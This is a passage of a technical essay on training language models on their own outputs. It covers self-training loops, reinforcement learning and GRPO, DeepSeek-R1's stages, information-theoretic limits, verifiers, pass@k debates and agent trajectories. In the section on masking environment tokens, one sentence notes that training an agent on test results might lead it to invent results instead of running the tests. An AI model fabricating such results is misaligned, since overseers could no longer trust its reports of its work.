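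The largest PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and 6.4 on unseen programming problems. The smaller models gained slightly less. More rounds helped in mathematics, but in programming nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second made results worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because performance on the training problems kept rising while performance on new ones didn't.

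Their most surprising result was that finetuning on the model's own solutions worked better than finetuning on human ones, with exactly one solution for each of about 5,000 mathematics problems in both cases. A possible reason is that the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, so finetuning has less to change apart from the reasoning. Solutions from another model should then help less, but the small PaLM 2 learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own. The large model had solved more of the problems, which probably outweighed any difference in style.

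The two projects disagree about technique. Zelikman and colleagues found that more random sampling made GPT-J worse, because it produced more correct answers with unsound reasoning. Singh and colleagues relied on random sampling and found that backward reasoning caused the same problem. The difference between the models may explain much of the disagreement. GPT-J's reasoning on addition became nonsense when sampling was more random, whereas a stronger model can vary its approach and still make sense.

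Both projects, however, finetuned the original model in every round instead of the latest version, so each round built on the previous one only through the data. When Singh and colleagues tried finetuning the latest version further on programming, it scored similarly on the task itself but clearly worse on a different set of programming problems.

### Reinforcement learning as the same loop

Reinforcement learning sounds like a different method, but with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise it follows the same direction. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $C$ be the set of correct answers. The success rate is

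$$p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y \mid x)$$

and this is also the expected reward. To increase it, the algorithm computes the gradient $\nabla p$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $p$ fastest. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, so

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y \in C} \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \in C\big]$$

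The gradient of the expected reward is the success rate times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over correct answers. Supervised finetuning on an answer $y$ also follows $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. So for a single problem, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the same direction as finetuning on the model's own correct answers. Incorrect answers have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing to the gradient, which has the same effect as filtering them out in step 3.

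The factor $p$ matters once there are many problems. If developers pool all correct attempts without a cap, a problem with a success rate of 80 percent has sixteen times the weight of one at 5 percent, and the result is the reinforcement learning gradient. If they first average over the correct attempts within each problem, the factor disappears. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this approximately maximizes $\log p$ instead of $p$. A cap like the one in ReST-EM falls between the two.

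The remaining difference between ReST-EM and reinforcement learning is how often they generate new samples. The equality above is exact only while the samples come from the current version of the model. ReST-EM generates a large batch, trains on it for many steps, and repeats this two or three times, so most of its training uses samples from an older version. Reinforcement learning generates new samples after one or a few small updates to the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 512 outputs per step. The model generated enough outputs for 16 steps at a time, so it went through the cycle of generating, checking and training about 650 times and produced more than 5 million outputs.

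Frequent updates keep the data on-policy but are difficult to organize, because the same machines must switch between generating and training. Singh and colleagues chose large batches for that reason.

### What failures add

Discarding incorrect attempts seems wasteful, particularly when they are 95 percent of the total. Most current methods use them. The algorithm behind DeepSeek's models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem it generates a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives each output an advantage:

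$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Each attempt with the rarer outcome has a stronger effect than each attempt with the more common one. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each incorrect one about −0.38. If 14 of 16 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 0.38 and each incorrect one about −2.6.

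The full objective adds two safeguards:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Once a good output's probability has risen by more than the factor $1+\varepsilon$, the clipped term stops raising it. The term $D_i$, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes distance from an earlier reference version of the model. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward from a partial answer. GRPO replaces those predictions with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO.

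Failures help by making the gradient estimate less noisy. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over all answers, correct and incorrect, is zero. Moving away from the average failure is therefore the same, apart from a scaling factor, as moving towards the average success. Failures would add no new direction if samples were unlimited, but with only 16, comparing each attempt with the group reduces the noise. If 14 attempts succeed and two fail, the two failures may be more informative about what matters in a solution than the fourteenth success.

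GRPO's division by the standard deviation has another effect, which Davis and Recht work out. It changes how much each problem counts. With many attempts per problem, each method multiplies $\nabla p$ by a factor that depends on the success rate:

| Success rate | Plain expected reward | Average over correct attempts | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 4.6 |

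Averaging over correct attempts strongly favors hard problems. GRPO gives hard problems and nearly mastered ones equal weight, and those in between less. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings, since a sufficiently flexible model would maximize all of them by always answering correctly. Their argument is purely mathematical, though, and real training stops long before a model always answers correctly.

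Two later papers favor the logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the number of successful samples instead of the total number. Generating more attempts then brings the objective closer to $\log p$, whereas with the usual division it only makes the estimate of $\nabla p$ more precise. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the gradient of $\log p$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Maximizing $\log p$ therefore rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in many attempts as well as for getting it right the first time.

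None of these weightings helps when every attempt at a problem fails, because all rewards in the group are then equal, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to training. At a success rate of 5 percent, all attempts fail in 44 percent of groups of 16. Zelikman and colleagues reported the same limitation in 2022, and training on failed attempts overcomes it only for problems that the model sometimes solves.

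### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that combines continuous reinforcement learning with the older practice of filtering and finetuning. The pipeline starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of good reasoning. A program compared final answers with known results or ran tests on code, and other rules rewarded the correct format. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, because attempts that included checking were rewarded more often. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese.

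DeepSeek then built R1 in four further stages:

1. It collected several thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero generated solutions, a filter removed incorrect and unreadable ones, and people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest in a conversational style. Finetuning V3-Base on them gave a model called Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on Dev1, with an added reward for keeping to one language, gave Dev2.
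3. Dev2 generated several solutions to each of a large set of problems. DeepSeek kept only correct ones and also removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks to the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples that remained. It then went back to V3-Base and finetuned it on the combined data, which gave Dev3.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, using both checkable problems and predicted human preferences, gave R1.

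| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Codeforces rating (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged answers to general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 87.6 |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is the most relevant to the case for inference-time data. Dev3 has none of Dev2's weights, so anything it gained from Dev2's reinforcement learning came through text. It still scored higher than Dev2 on all four measures in the table. The combined data was only about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had pretrained V3-Base. Generating it took 5,000 GPU hours, out of 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together.

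The comparison is confounded because the finetuning data also included material from the earlier DeepSeek-V3, which had judged some of the reasoning samples. The scores also do not show whether restarting from V3-Base worked better than continuing from Dev2 would have. DeepSeek notes that V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, so the loop did not start from purely human text.

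R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the science questions, and on the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8 percent against R1-Zero's 88.1. DeepSeek attributes the drop from R1-Zero to Dev1 to the small size of the first set of readable examples. The stages after Dev1 recovered only part of the loss on these two tests. That loss was presumably acceptable for a product, because R1 gave readable answers and handled general requests much better.

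R1 spread the approach widely. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called it "quite influential" for work on reinforcement learning in 2025. The January 2026 revision of DeepSeek's paper documents the intermediate models, the data and the costs, so outsiders can follow each step. The evidence about closed models is more indirect. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 points to large gains from reinforcement learning, but it can't show how OpenAI generated or filtered its data, or whether the company ever finetuned a base model again on a later version's outputs.

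DeepSeek's account suggests why developers would keep both forms of the loop. The company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because slow tests held up training, and it named rejection sampling as one possible solution. With rejection sampling, developers can generate and check attempts before training, so a slow verifier doesn't leave the training machines idle.

### Fresh data or one large batch

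Repeating the loop is more complicated than generating all the data at once, but it may help because a better model solves problems that the earlier one couldn't. Suppose the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time. Ninety-six attempts then have a 62 percent chance of producing a solution. If a first round of finetuning on other problems raises the rate to 5 percent, 32 new attempts have an 81 percent chance.

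Singh and colleagues tested this with the largest PaLM 2 model, trained on its own output. Three rounds of the loop reached 41.9 percent on the mathematics test, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3 percent. The difference favors repeated rounds but is small, and they didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation. In another of their experiments, 4,000 training problems gave slightly worse results than 2,000, which they attribute to such variation. Anthony and colleagues found a clearer advantage in Hex. Adding small batches of expert moves and retraining each time often worked substantially better than using three large batches, although the small-batch version also kept older data that the large-batch version discarded.

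Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, used a teacher model to generate the data, so their experiments are about distillation. The students were four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained on a different set of mathematics or logic problems. In each round, they selected 1,000 existing problems based on the student's current performance. The teacher, GPT-4o or o3-mini, wrote a new problem and solution modeled on each one, and the student trained again on everything collected so far. For comparison, they also selected problems at random, which they treat as equivalent to generating all the data in advance. Random selection needed 33 to 100 percent more data to match the best method.

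The most reliable way to choose problems was to pick those where the student assigned the lowest probability to its own answer. This was also one of the methods that used the least computation. Having a large model grade the student's answers worked somewhat less well and used far more computation. Choosing hard problems worked because the teacher's new problems tended to be hard as well.

These results support adapting the data to the model as it improves, but they cover only the choice of problems, because the solutions always came from a stronger model that did not change. In the full loop, the model that writes the solutions also changes, which could make fresh data more valuable or pass its new mistakes into the next round. The best direct evidence here on the effect of that change is Singh and colleagues' difference of 1.6 points.

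## Whether the model's output contains anything new

The second premise of Plaat and colleagues is that using a model produces data that existing corpora lack. This is true in the sense that almost any long text a model writes is a new sequence of words, but a random number generator produces new sequences too. To make up for a shortage of human text, a model's output has to contain something useful that its weights didn't already hold, and a short mathematical argument suggests that it can't.

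### The data-processing inequality

Let $W$ be some facts about the world, $\Theta$ the model's weights, and $T$ any amount of text that the model writes without outside input. The mutual information $I(W;T)$ is the average number of bits by which reading $T$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. Given the weights, the text depends only on the random choice of tokens, which has nothing to do with $W$, so $I(W;T \mid \Theta) = 0$. Therefore

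$$I(W;T) \le I(W;\Theta,T) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;T \mid \Theta) = I(W;\Theta)$$

The data-processing inequality implies that the text a model generates can't carry more information about the world than its weights do. The same limit applies to anything developers do with the text afterwards, such as having the same model grade it or training a new model on it, as long as they add no outside information.

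Suppose a model is unsure when a village bridge opened, and answers 1931 in 70 percent of attempts and 1937 in the rest. In a thousand samples, about 700 answers will be 1931, and a model trained to imitate them will be just as unsure. If 1937 is correct, no way of sorting the samples will reveal it. The algebra of reinforcement learning gives the same result, since finetuning on unselected answers does not, on average, move the weights in any particular direction.

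Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) begin *Self-Improvement in Language Models* by accepting that self-training can't create information the model lacks, then ask why it improves performance anyway. Part of the answer is that the data-processing inequality limits the information a model can gain, but not its skill at using what it already has. Someone who knows how to multiply can write out the products of all pairs of two-digit numbers and memorize the table. The rules of arithmetic already determined everything in the table, but the person will now answer faster and make fewer mistakes.

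There are three replies to the objection. Computation can make explicit what the weights hold only implicitly, a verifier can add information through its verdicts, and an environment can add observations. Under the first reply, the inequality holds but doesn't matter much, while the other two rely on information from outside the model.

### What computation adds

Claude Shannon's information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a theorem adds nothing to the axioms. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this assumption makes the theory a poor guide to what a real model can learn. Their simplest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. In Shannon's terms, the string contains no more information than the seed. But if the generator is good, no program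 that runs in a feasible time can distinguish its output from truly random bits, so for any realistic observer the generator has produced new unpredictable bits.

Unpredictable bits are not worth learning, so Finzi and colleagues separate them from structure. They consider the shortest description of a dataset that an observer with limited computing power can use. One part is a program that captures the patterns, and the other records what the program fails to predict. They call the size of the first part epiplexity and the size of the second time-bounded entropy. A file of randomly generated passwords has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Pictures of animals have plenty of structure, but shuffling their pixels destroys it. As a rough measure of epiplexity, they take the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss, which is large if the model keeps finding patterns for a long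 time.

By this measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine which squares on a grid are filled at each step. Running the rules produces recognizable objects, such as gliders that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power would apply the rules to every square, but a limited observer does better by learning the kinds of objects and how they behave. A model trained on the grids can therefore end up with more structure than the program that produced them.

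This is a good reply for mathematics, code and games, where the rules determine the answer but working it out takes effort. It doesn't apply to the date of the bridge. It also doesn't show that the results of a computation are true or useful, since a model can reason at length from sound premises to a false conclusion. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. For example, a model could learn a great deal about gliders without getting better at repairing an online shop.

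### An algorithm found in no corpus

A result from October 2026 shows how much computation can add. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two classic problems, based on a method that an internal Anthropic model had discovered. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, computer scientists had hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

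Both hypotheses were false. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible (for a billion numbers, $n^{0.0008}$ is about 1.02), but no corpus could have contained the algorithm, because nobody had found it. The ingredients, however, were old. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Known conversions turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network: for certain pairs of points, is there a third point connected to both?
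2. If the third point always comes from a small group of $D$ points, and the pairs come from two large groups of $N$ points, the answers are entries in the product of an $N \times D$ matrix and a $D \times N$ matrix.
3. Only about $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of the $N^2$ entries matter. Computing these one at a time takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps, and computing the whole product takes slightly more than $N^2$.
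4. The new algorithm modifies a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, built on an identity of Arnold Schönhage's from 1981. It skips the operations that affect only unwanted entries and needs about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security rests on a related problem. The model instead produced the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. The two researchers then simplified and strengthened the result, and an internal Anthropic model verified the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

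In Shannon's terms, those 16 million tokens contained no new information about mathematics, since a program that tried every possible proof in order of length would eventually have found the same result. But that program would not have finished in any useful amount of time, so the inequality holds here but has almost no practical relevance. The case is strong evidence that a model can write something valuable that was in no corpus. It doesn't show that finetuning on the session would make a model better at the next open problem. It is also weak evidence about typical output, because Anthropic shared a session that had gone extremely well and readers can't know how many others failed.

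### What a check adds

If an event has probability $p$, learning that it happened provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. A verdict on one attempt therefore carries more information the more surprising it is:

| Success rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
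| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |

At a success rate of 5 percent, a pass provides 4.32 bits and a failure provides 0.07 bits. The average is therefore $0.05 \times 4.32 + 0.95 \times 0.07$, or about 0.29 bits per attempt.

These averages restrict how far a verifier can raise the limit set by the data-processing inequality. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced a little over 5 million outputs in training. The verdicts on whether they were correct carried at most one bit each, or less than 0.7 megabytes in total. The real amount was smaller, because repeated attempts at a problem are checked against the same answer key. Yet the model's accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold. Less than a megabyte of verdicts could hardly have contained the mathematics behind that improvement, but it could indicate which of the model's existing approaches to prefer.

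Not every verifier adds information in Shannon's sense. An answer key or a test suite does, because it contains facts that people put there, such as an invoice's correct total of 12.5. A proof checker is a fixed program whose verdict follows entirely from the proof, so it adds only computation, which is valuable for the reasons Finzi and colleagues give.

Pretraining text provides far more bits than a verdict on whether the model's attempt succeeded. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, each token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and only a few once the model can predict most of what comes next. At three bits per token, 10,000 tokens of human text provide up to 30,000 bits. If the model succeeds one time in twenty, a verdict on an attempt of the same length provides 0.29 bits on average, about 100,000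 times less.

Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, although by that reckoning it should barely work. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests an explanation, which it warns is speculative. The few bits from a verifier are more useful than those in ordinary text because they all concern the task, while most bits in ordinary text reflect details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. On this view, reinforcement learning moves the weights a short distance in a very precise direction, so it works only if pretraining has already brought the model close to competence.

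That seems a good explanation of the contrast with pretraining. It is less convincing as the post's explanation of why finetuning on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. For a single problem with rewards of 0 and 1, the two methods follow the same gradient on average, so the extra "noise" from predicting every token of a correct solution should affect both. Reinforcement learning's advantage more likely comes from its fresher samples and its use of failed attempts.

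A model can improve without any information from the verifier. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* discusses experiments in which Qwen 2.5 models improved even though the rewards were random. It attributes this mainly to the ratio and clipping in the GRPO objective, which can still change the model when the advantages are random. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier's verdicts, at least for Qwen 2.5.

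### When the model is its own verifier

A model can also judge its own answers. This adds no information about the world, by the data-processing inequality, but it can still help if the model is better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes an extreme case from 2026, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The counterexample was very hard to find, but it is a list of polynomials that any mathematician can check by hand.

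Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the asymmetry into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of the answers from model $f$, and $J(f_g)$ the average score of those that remain after model $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. Then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose that 40 percent of a model's answers are correct and that, as a judge, it accepts 80 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the incorrect ones. Of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 24 incorrect ones, so 57 percent of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 17 points. If it accepted correct and incorrect answers equally often, the gap would be zero and finetuning on the accepted answers would achieve nothing.

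Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of Qwen, Llama and Yi models, using 128 answers to each question from two sets of mathematics problems. With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models had no positive gap, even though they answered some questions correctly. When the gap was divided by the room left for improvement, it grew steadily with pretraining computation under certain methods, such as having the model explain its judgment and then give a score. Most models showed no gap on questions that required retrieving facts. This may be because a model that doesn't know a fact, such as the date in the bridge example, has no better basis for judging an answer than for giving one.

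The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds of repeating the cycle, and larger models didn't take longer to get there. The answers also became less varied. Pretraining seems to give a model a limited capacity to improve by judging its own answers, and a few rounds use it up.

Huang and colleagues describe what happens to the model in this process as sharpening: answers that the model already rates highly become more probable. In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. Reinforcement learning with this rating as the reward, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi$, leads to

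$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an answer has a probability of 70 percent and its only alternative has 30 percent, training raises the first to 84 percent. This improves accuracy if the more probable answer is the solution to an equation, but makes the model more confident in its mistake if that answer is the wrong date for the bridge.

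A model can need training to produce its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Computing the probability of a complete answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is, in the worst case, intractable. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the model's knowledge as hidden by the difficulty of this search. They generated 50 answers per question and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of taking the most probable token at each step. Finetuning on answers chosen this way also improved performance on the models and tasks they tried.

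In their theory, filtering and finetuning works if the original model already gives enough probability to good answers, a property they call coverage. They prove that a version of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can succeed with less coverage.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a real verifier does more than sharpen. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if training teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve even in many attempts. They compared models before and after training, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

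The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. In a controlled run with 2,000 training problems, accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 kept falling.

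Training can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts, and training raises the rate to 95 percent on the first but lowers it to 0.1 percent on the second. Average accuracy rises from 5 to about 48 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, but the trained model has only a 23 percent chance of solving the second, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 61 percent.

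Lucky guesses could inflate these scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The programming results showed the same pattern and are probably stronger evidence, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

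They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, as one would expect if training had only made existing solutions more frequent. This check used only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model finetuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its original version at every $k$ they tested. This fits the data-processing inequality, since a teacher is a source of information outside the student.

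One possible reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), which *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually overtake the original model. But pass@256 was falling during their own run, so longer training would have to reverse that trend. Their other experiments suggest that limited exploration is part of the problem. Using 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, although the original model still scored higher at large $k$.

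Better rewards may help too. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, took a model that had failed certain problems in all 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning with rewards for intermediate steps, the model solved many of those problems through repeated sampling. According to Setlur and Kumar, ordinary training mostly raises the probability of solutions that the model has already found.

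*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that a model can extend it alone, because the method relies on a teacher.

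The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved, but describes a consensus that the outcome depends on the model's initial ability. Reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities on problems the model can already solve, but it may produce new behavior on problems near the edge of the model's competence.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Under this definition, expansion is impossible for any model that gives every token a nonzero probability, because such a model would eventually write every text that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would succeed with an astronomical number of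 attempts, so they limit the number of attempts, $k$, to values that are practical to run. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has a 0.03 percent chance of solving it in 256. Training that raised its success rate to 50 percent would matter to most users, even though the problem was already within the model's capability boundary.

Training a model on its own output can be worthwhile even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right. With all six algorithms they compared, the trained model's score from one attempt was more than 40 points below the original model's score from 256 attempts, on new problems of the same kind as those in training. The trained models could therefore still improve a lot on problems the original can already solve in some of its attempts, though these gains don't make up for a shortage of human text.

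### What an environment adds

The third and most direct reply is that some of the text doesn't come from the model. When the coding agent opened `invoice.py`, the file's contents came from the shop's software, not the agent's weights. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to the resulting record, because part of the text depends on the world without passing through the weights. At three bits per token, a 1,000-token file could supply 3,000 bits, about as much as 10,000 pass-or-fail verdicts at a 5 percent success rate.

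Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish data that a model generates from its own parameters from data it gets by acting and receiving feedback. They describe the first kind as entirely new experience, which overstates its novelty, because it can contain new results of computation but not new observations. Only the second kind could settle the date of the bridge, for example if the model searched the village archive.

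Interaction also changes which problems an agent can solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* therefore measures how success depends on both the number of attempts and the number of steps allowed in the environment. An agent that cannot open files would have to guess how the shop calculates its invoices, and hundreds of attempts might not be enough. If it can run a few commands, it can read the files to find out. Yue and colleagues give the lack of such interaction as one possible reason the models they studied learned nothing fundamentally new.

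Data that contains more bits of information doesn't always give a model more to learn. For example, a server log full of random session codes is highly unpredictable, but a model learns almost nothing from it. A model can also fail to learn from useful observations if developers train it only on the tokens it generated.

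## Data from acting in software and with robots

An environment's responses can contain facts that the model's weights lack, but those facts help the training loop only after finetuning has put them into the weights. For a coding agent or a robot, whether this happens depends on which parts of each interaction record developers train on and how many records they can collect. Most real-world environments respond more slowly than a unit test, which limits the number of records.

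### Which parts of a trajectory train the model

A trajectory alternates between actions $a_t$, which the model writes, and observations $o_t$, which the environment returns. If $h_t$ is everything in the context before action $a_t$, the probability of the whole trajectory is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model and $E$ for the environment. Reinforcement learning makes trajectories with high rewards more probable, so it needs the gradient of the logarithm:

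$$\nabla \log P(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The environment's factors drop out of the gradient because changing the model's weights doesn't change how a test suite responds to a command. Masking means leaving the environment's tokens out of the training objective. In reinforcement learning, masking gives the correct gradient for raising the expected reward.

In supervised finetuning, masking is a choice. Training an agent to write test results might encourage it to invent them instead of running the tests, and the environment's tokens could dominate the objective. The alternative, which *Don't Mask the Environment* proposes, is to include the observations with a weight $\lambda$ and minimize

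$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) + \lambda \log \pi(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)\big]$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ masks the environment. Setting $\lambda = 1$ treats the trajectory like a page from a pretraining corpus.

In the online shop, the agent's first edit broke the invoice test. With masking, the model learns only to make that edit. If it also has to predict the test result, training pushes it to represent the connection between the cart and the invoice. A model that predicts the invoice will break should be more likely to open `invoice.py` before editing anything.

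Predicting observations also depends less on developers being able to tell good data from bad. Imitation needs good actions, but the environment's response to a foolish command is just as accurate as its response to a sensible one. Developers can therefore get useful training data from every failed trajectory without a verifier. But the model learns what happens after an action, not which action to take, so this training has to be combined with another method.

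### Learning from the agent's own alternatives

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), from researchers at Meta and Ohio State University, combines an agent's own experience with expert demonstrations. An agent that only imitates demonstrations learns little about the consequences of wrong moves, because experts rarely make them. In this method, the agent follows the expert to some point in a task, tries its own actions there, and records the state that each one leads to, without anyone scoring the results. Starting from the expert's path also lets the agent explore late stages of a task, which it would seldom reach by itself.

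The method uses these records in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the model learns to predict the state that follows each action before it learns to act. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, so the agent doesn't have to run a separate simulator when it plans. In self-reflection, the model compares its own action with the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trains on the explanation. The Decoder's *Meta and Ohio State unveil early experience as a new training method* gives the example of a shopping agent explaining that a more expensive item would have exceeded the budget.

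Both methods consistently improved on plain imitation across eight environments and several families of models. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* reports that the gains were larger on unfamiliar kinds of tasks than on familiar ones, and that later reinforcement learning reached higher scores when it started from these models. One would expect larger gains on unfamiliar tasks if the agents had learned how their environments behave instead of memorizing the expert's moves. But the agents also trained on more text than demonstrations alone provide, which may account for part of the improvement.

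The method still needs an expert, even though it needs no reward. Self-reflection in particular assumes that the expert's action was better than the agent's alternative. If the two were equally good, the model will generate a plausible argument for a false conclusion and then train on it. Backward reasoning in STaR had a similar weakness because the model also generated reasoning for an answer it already had.

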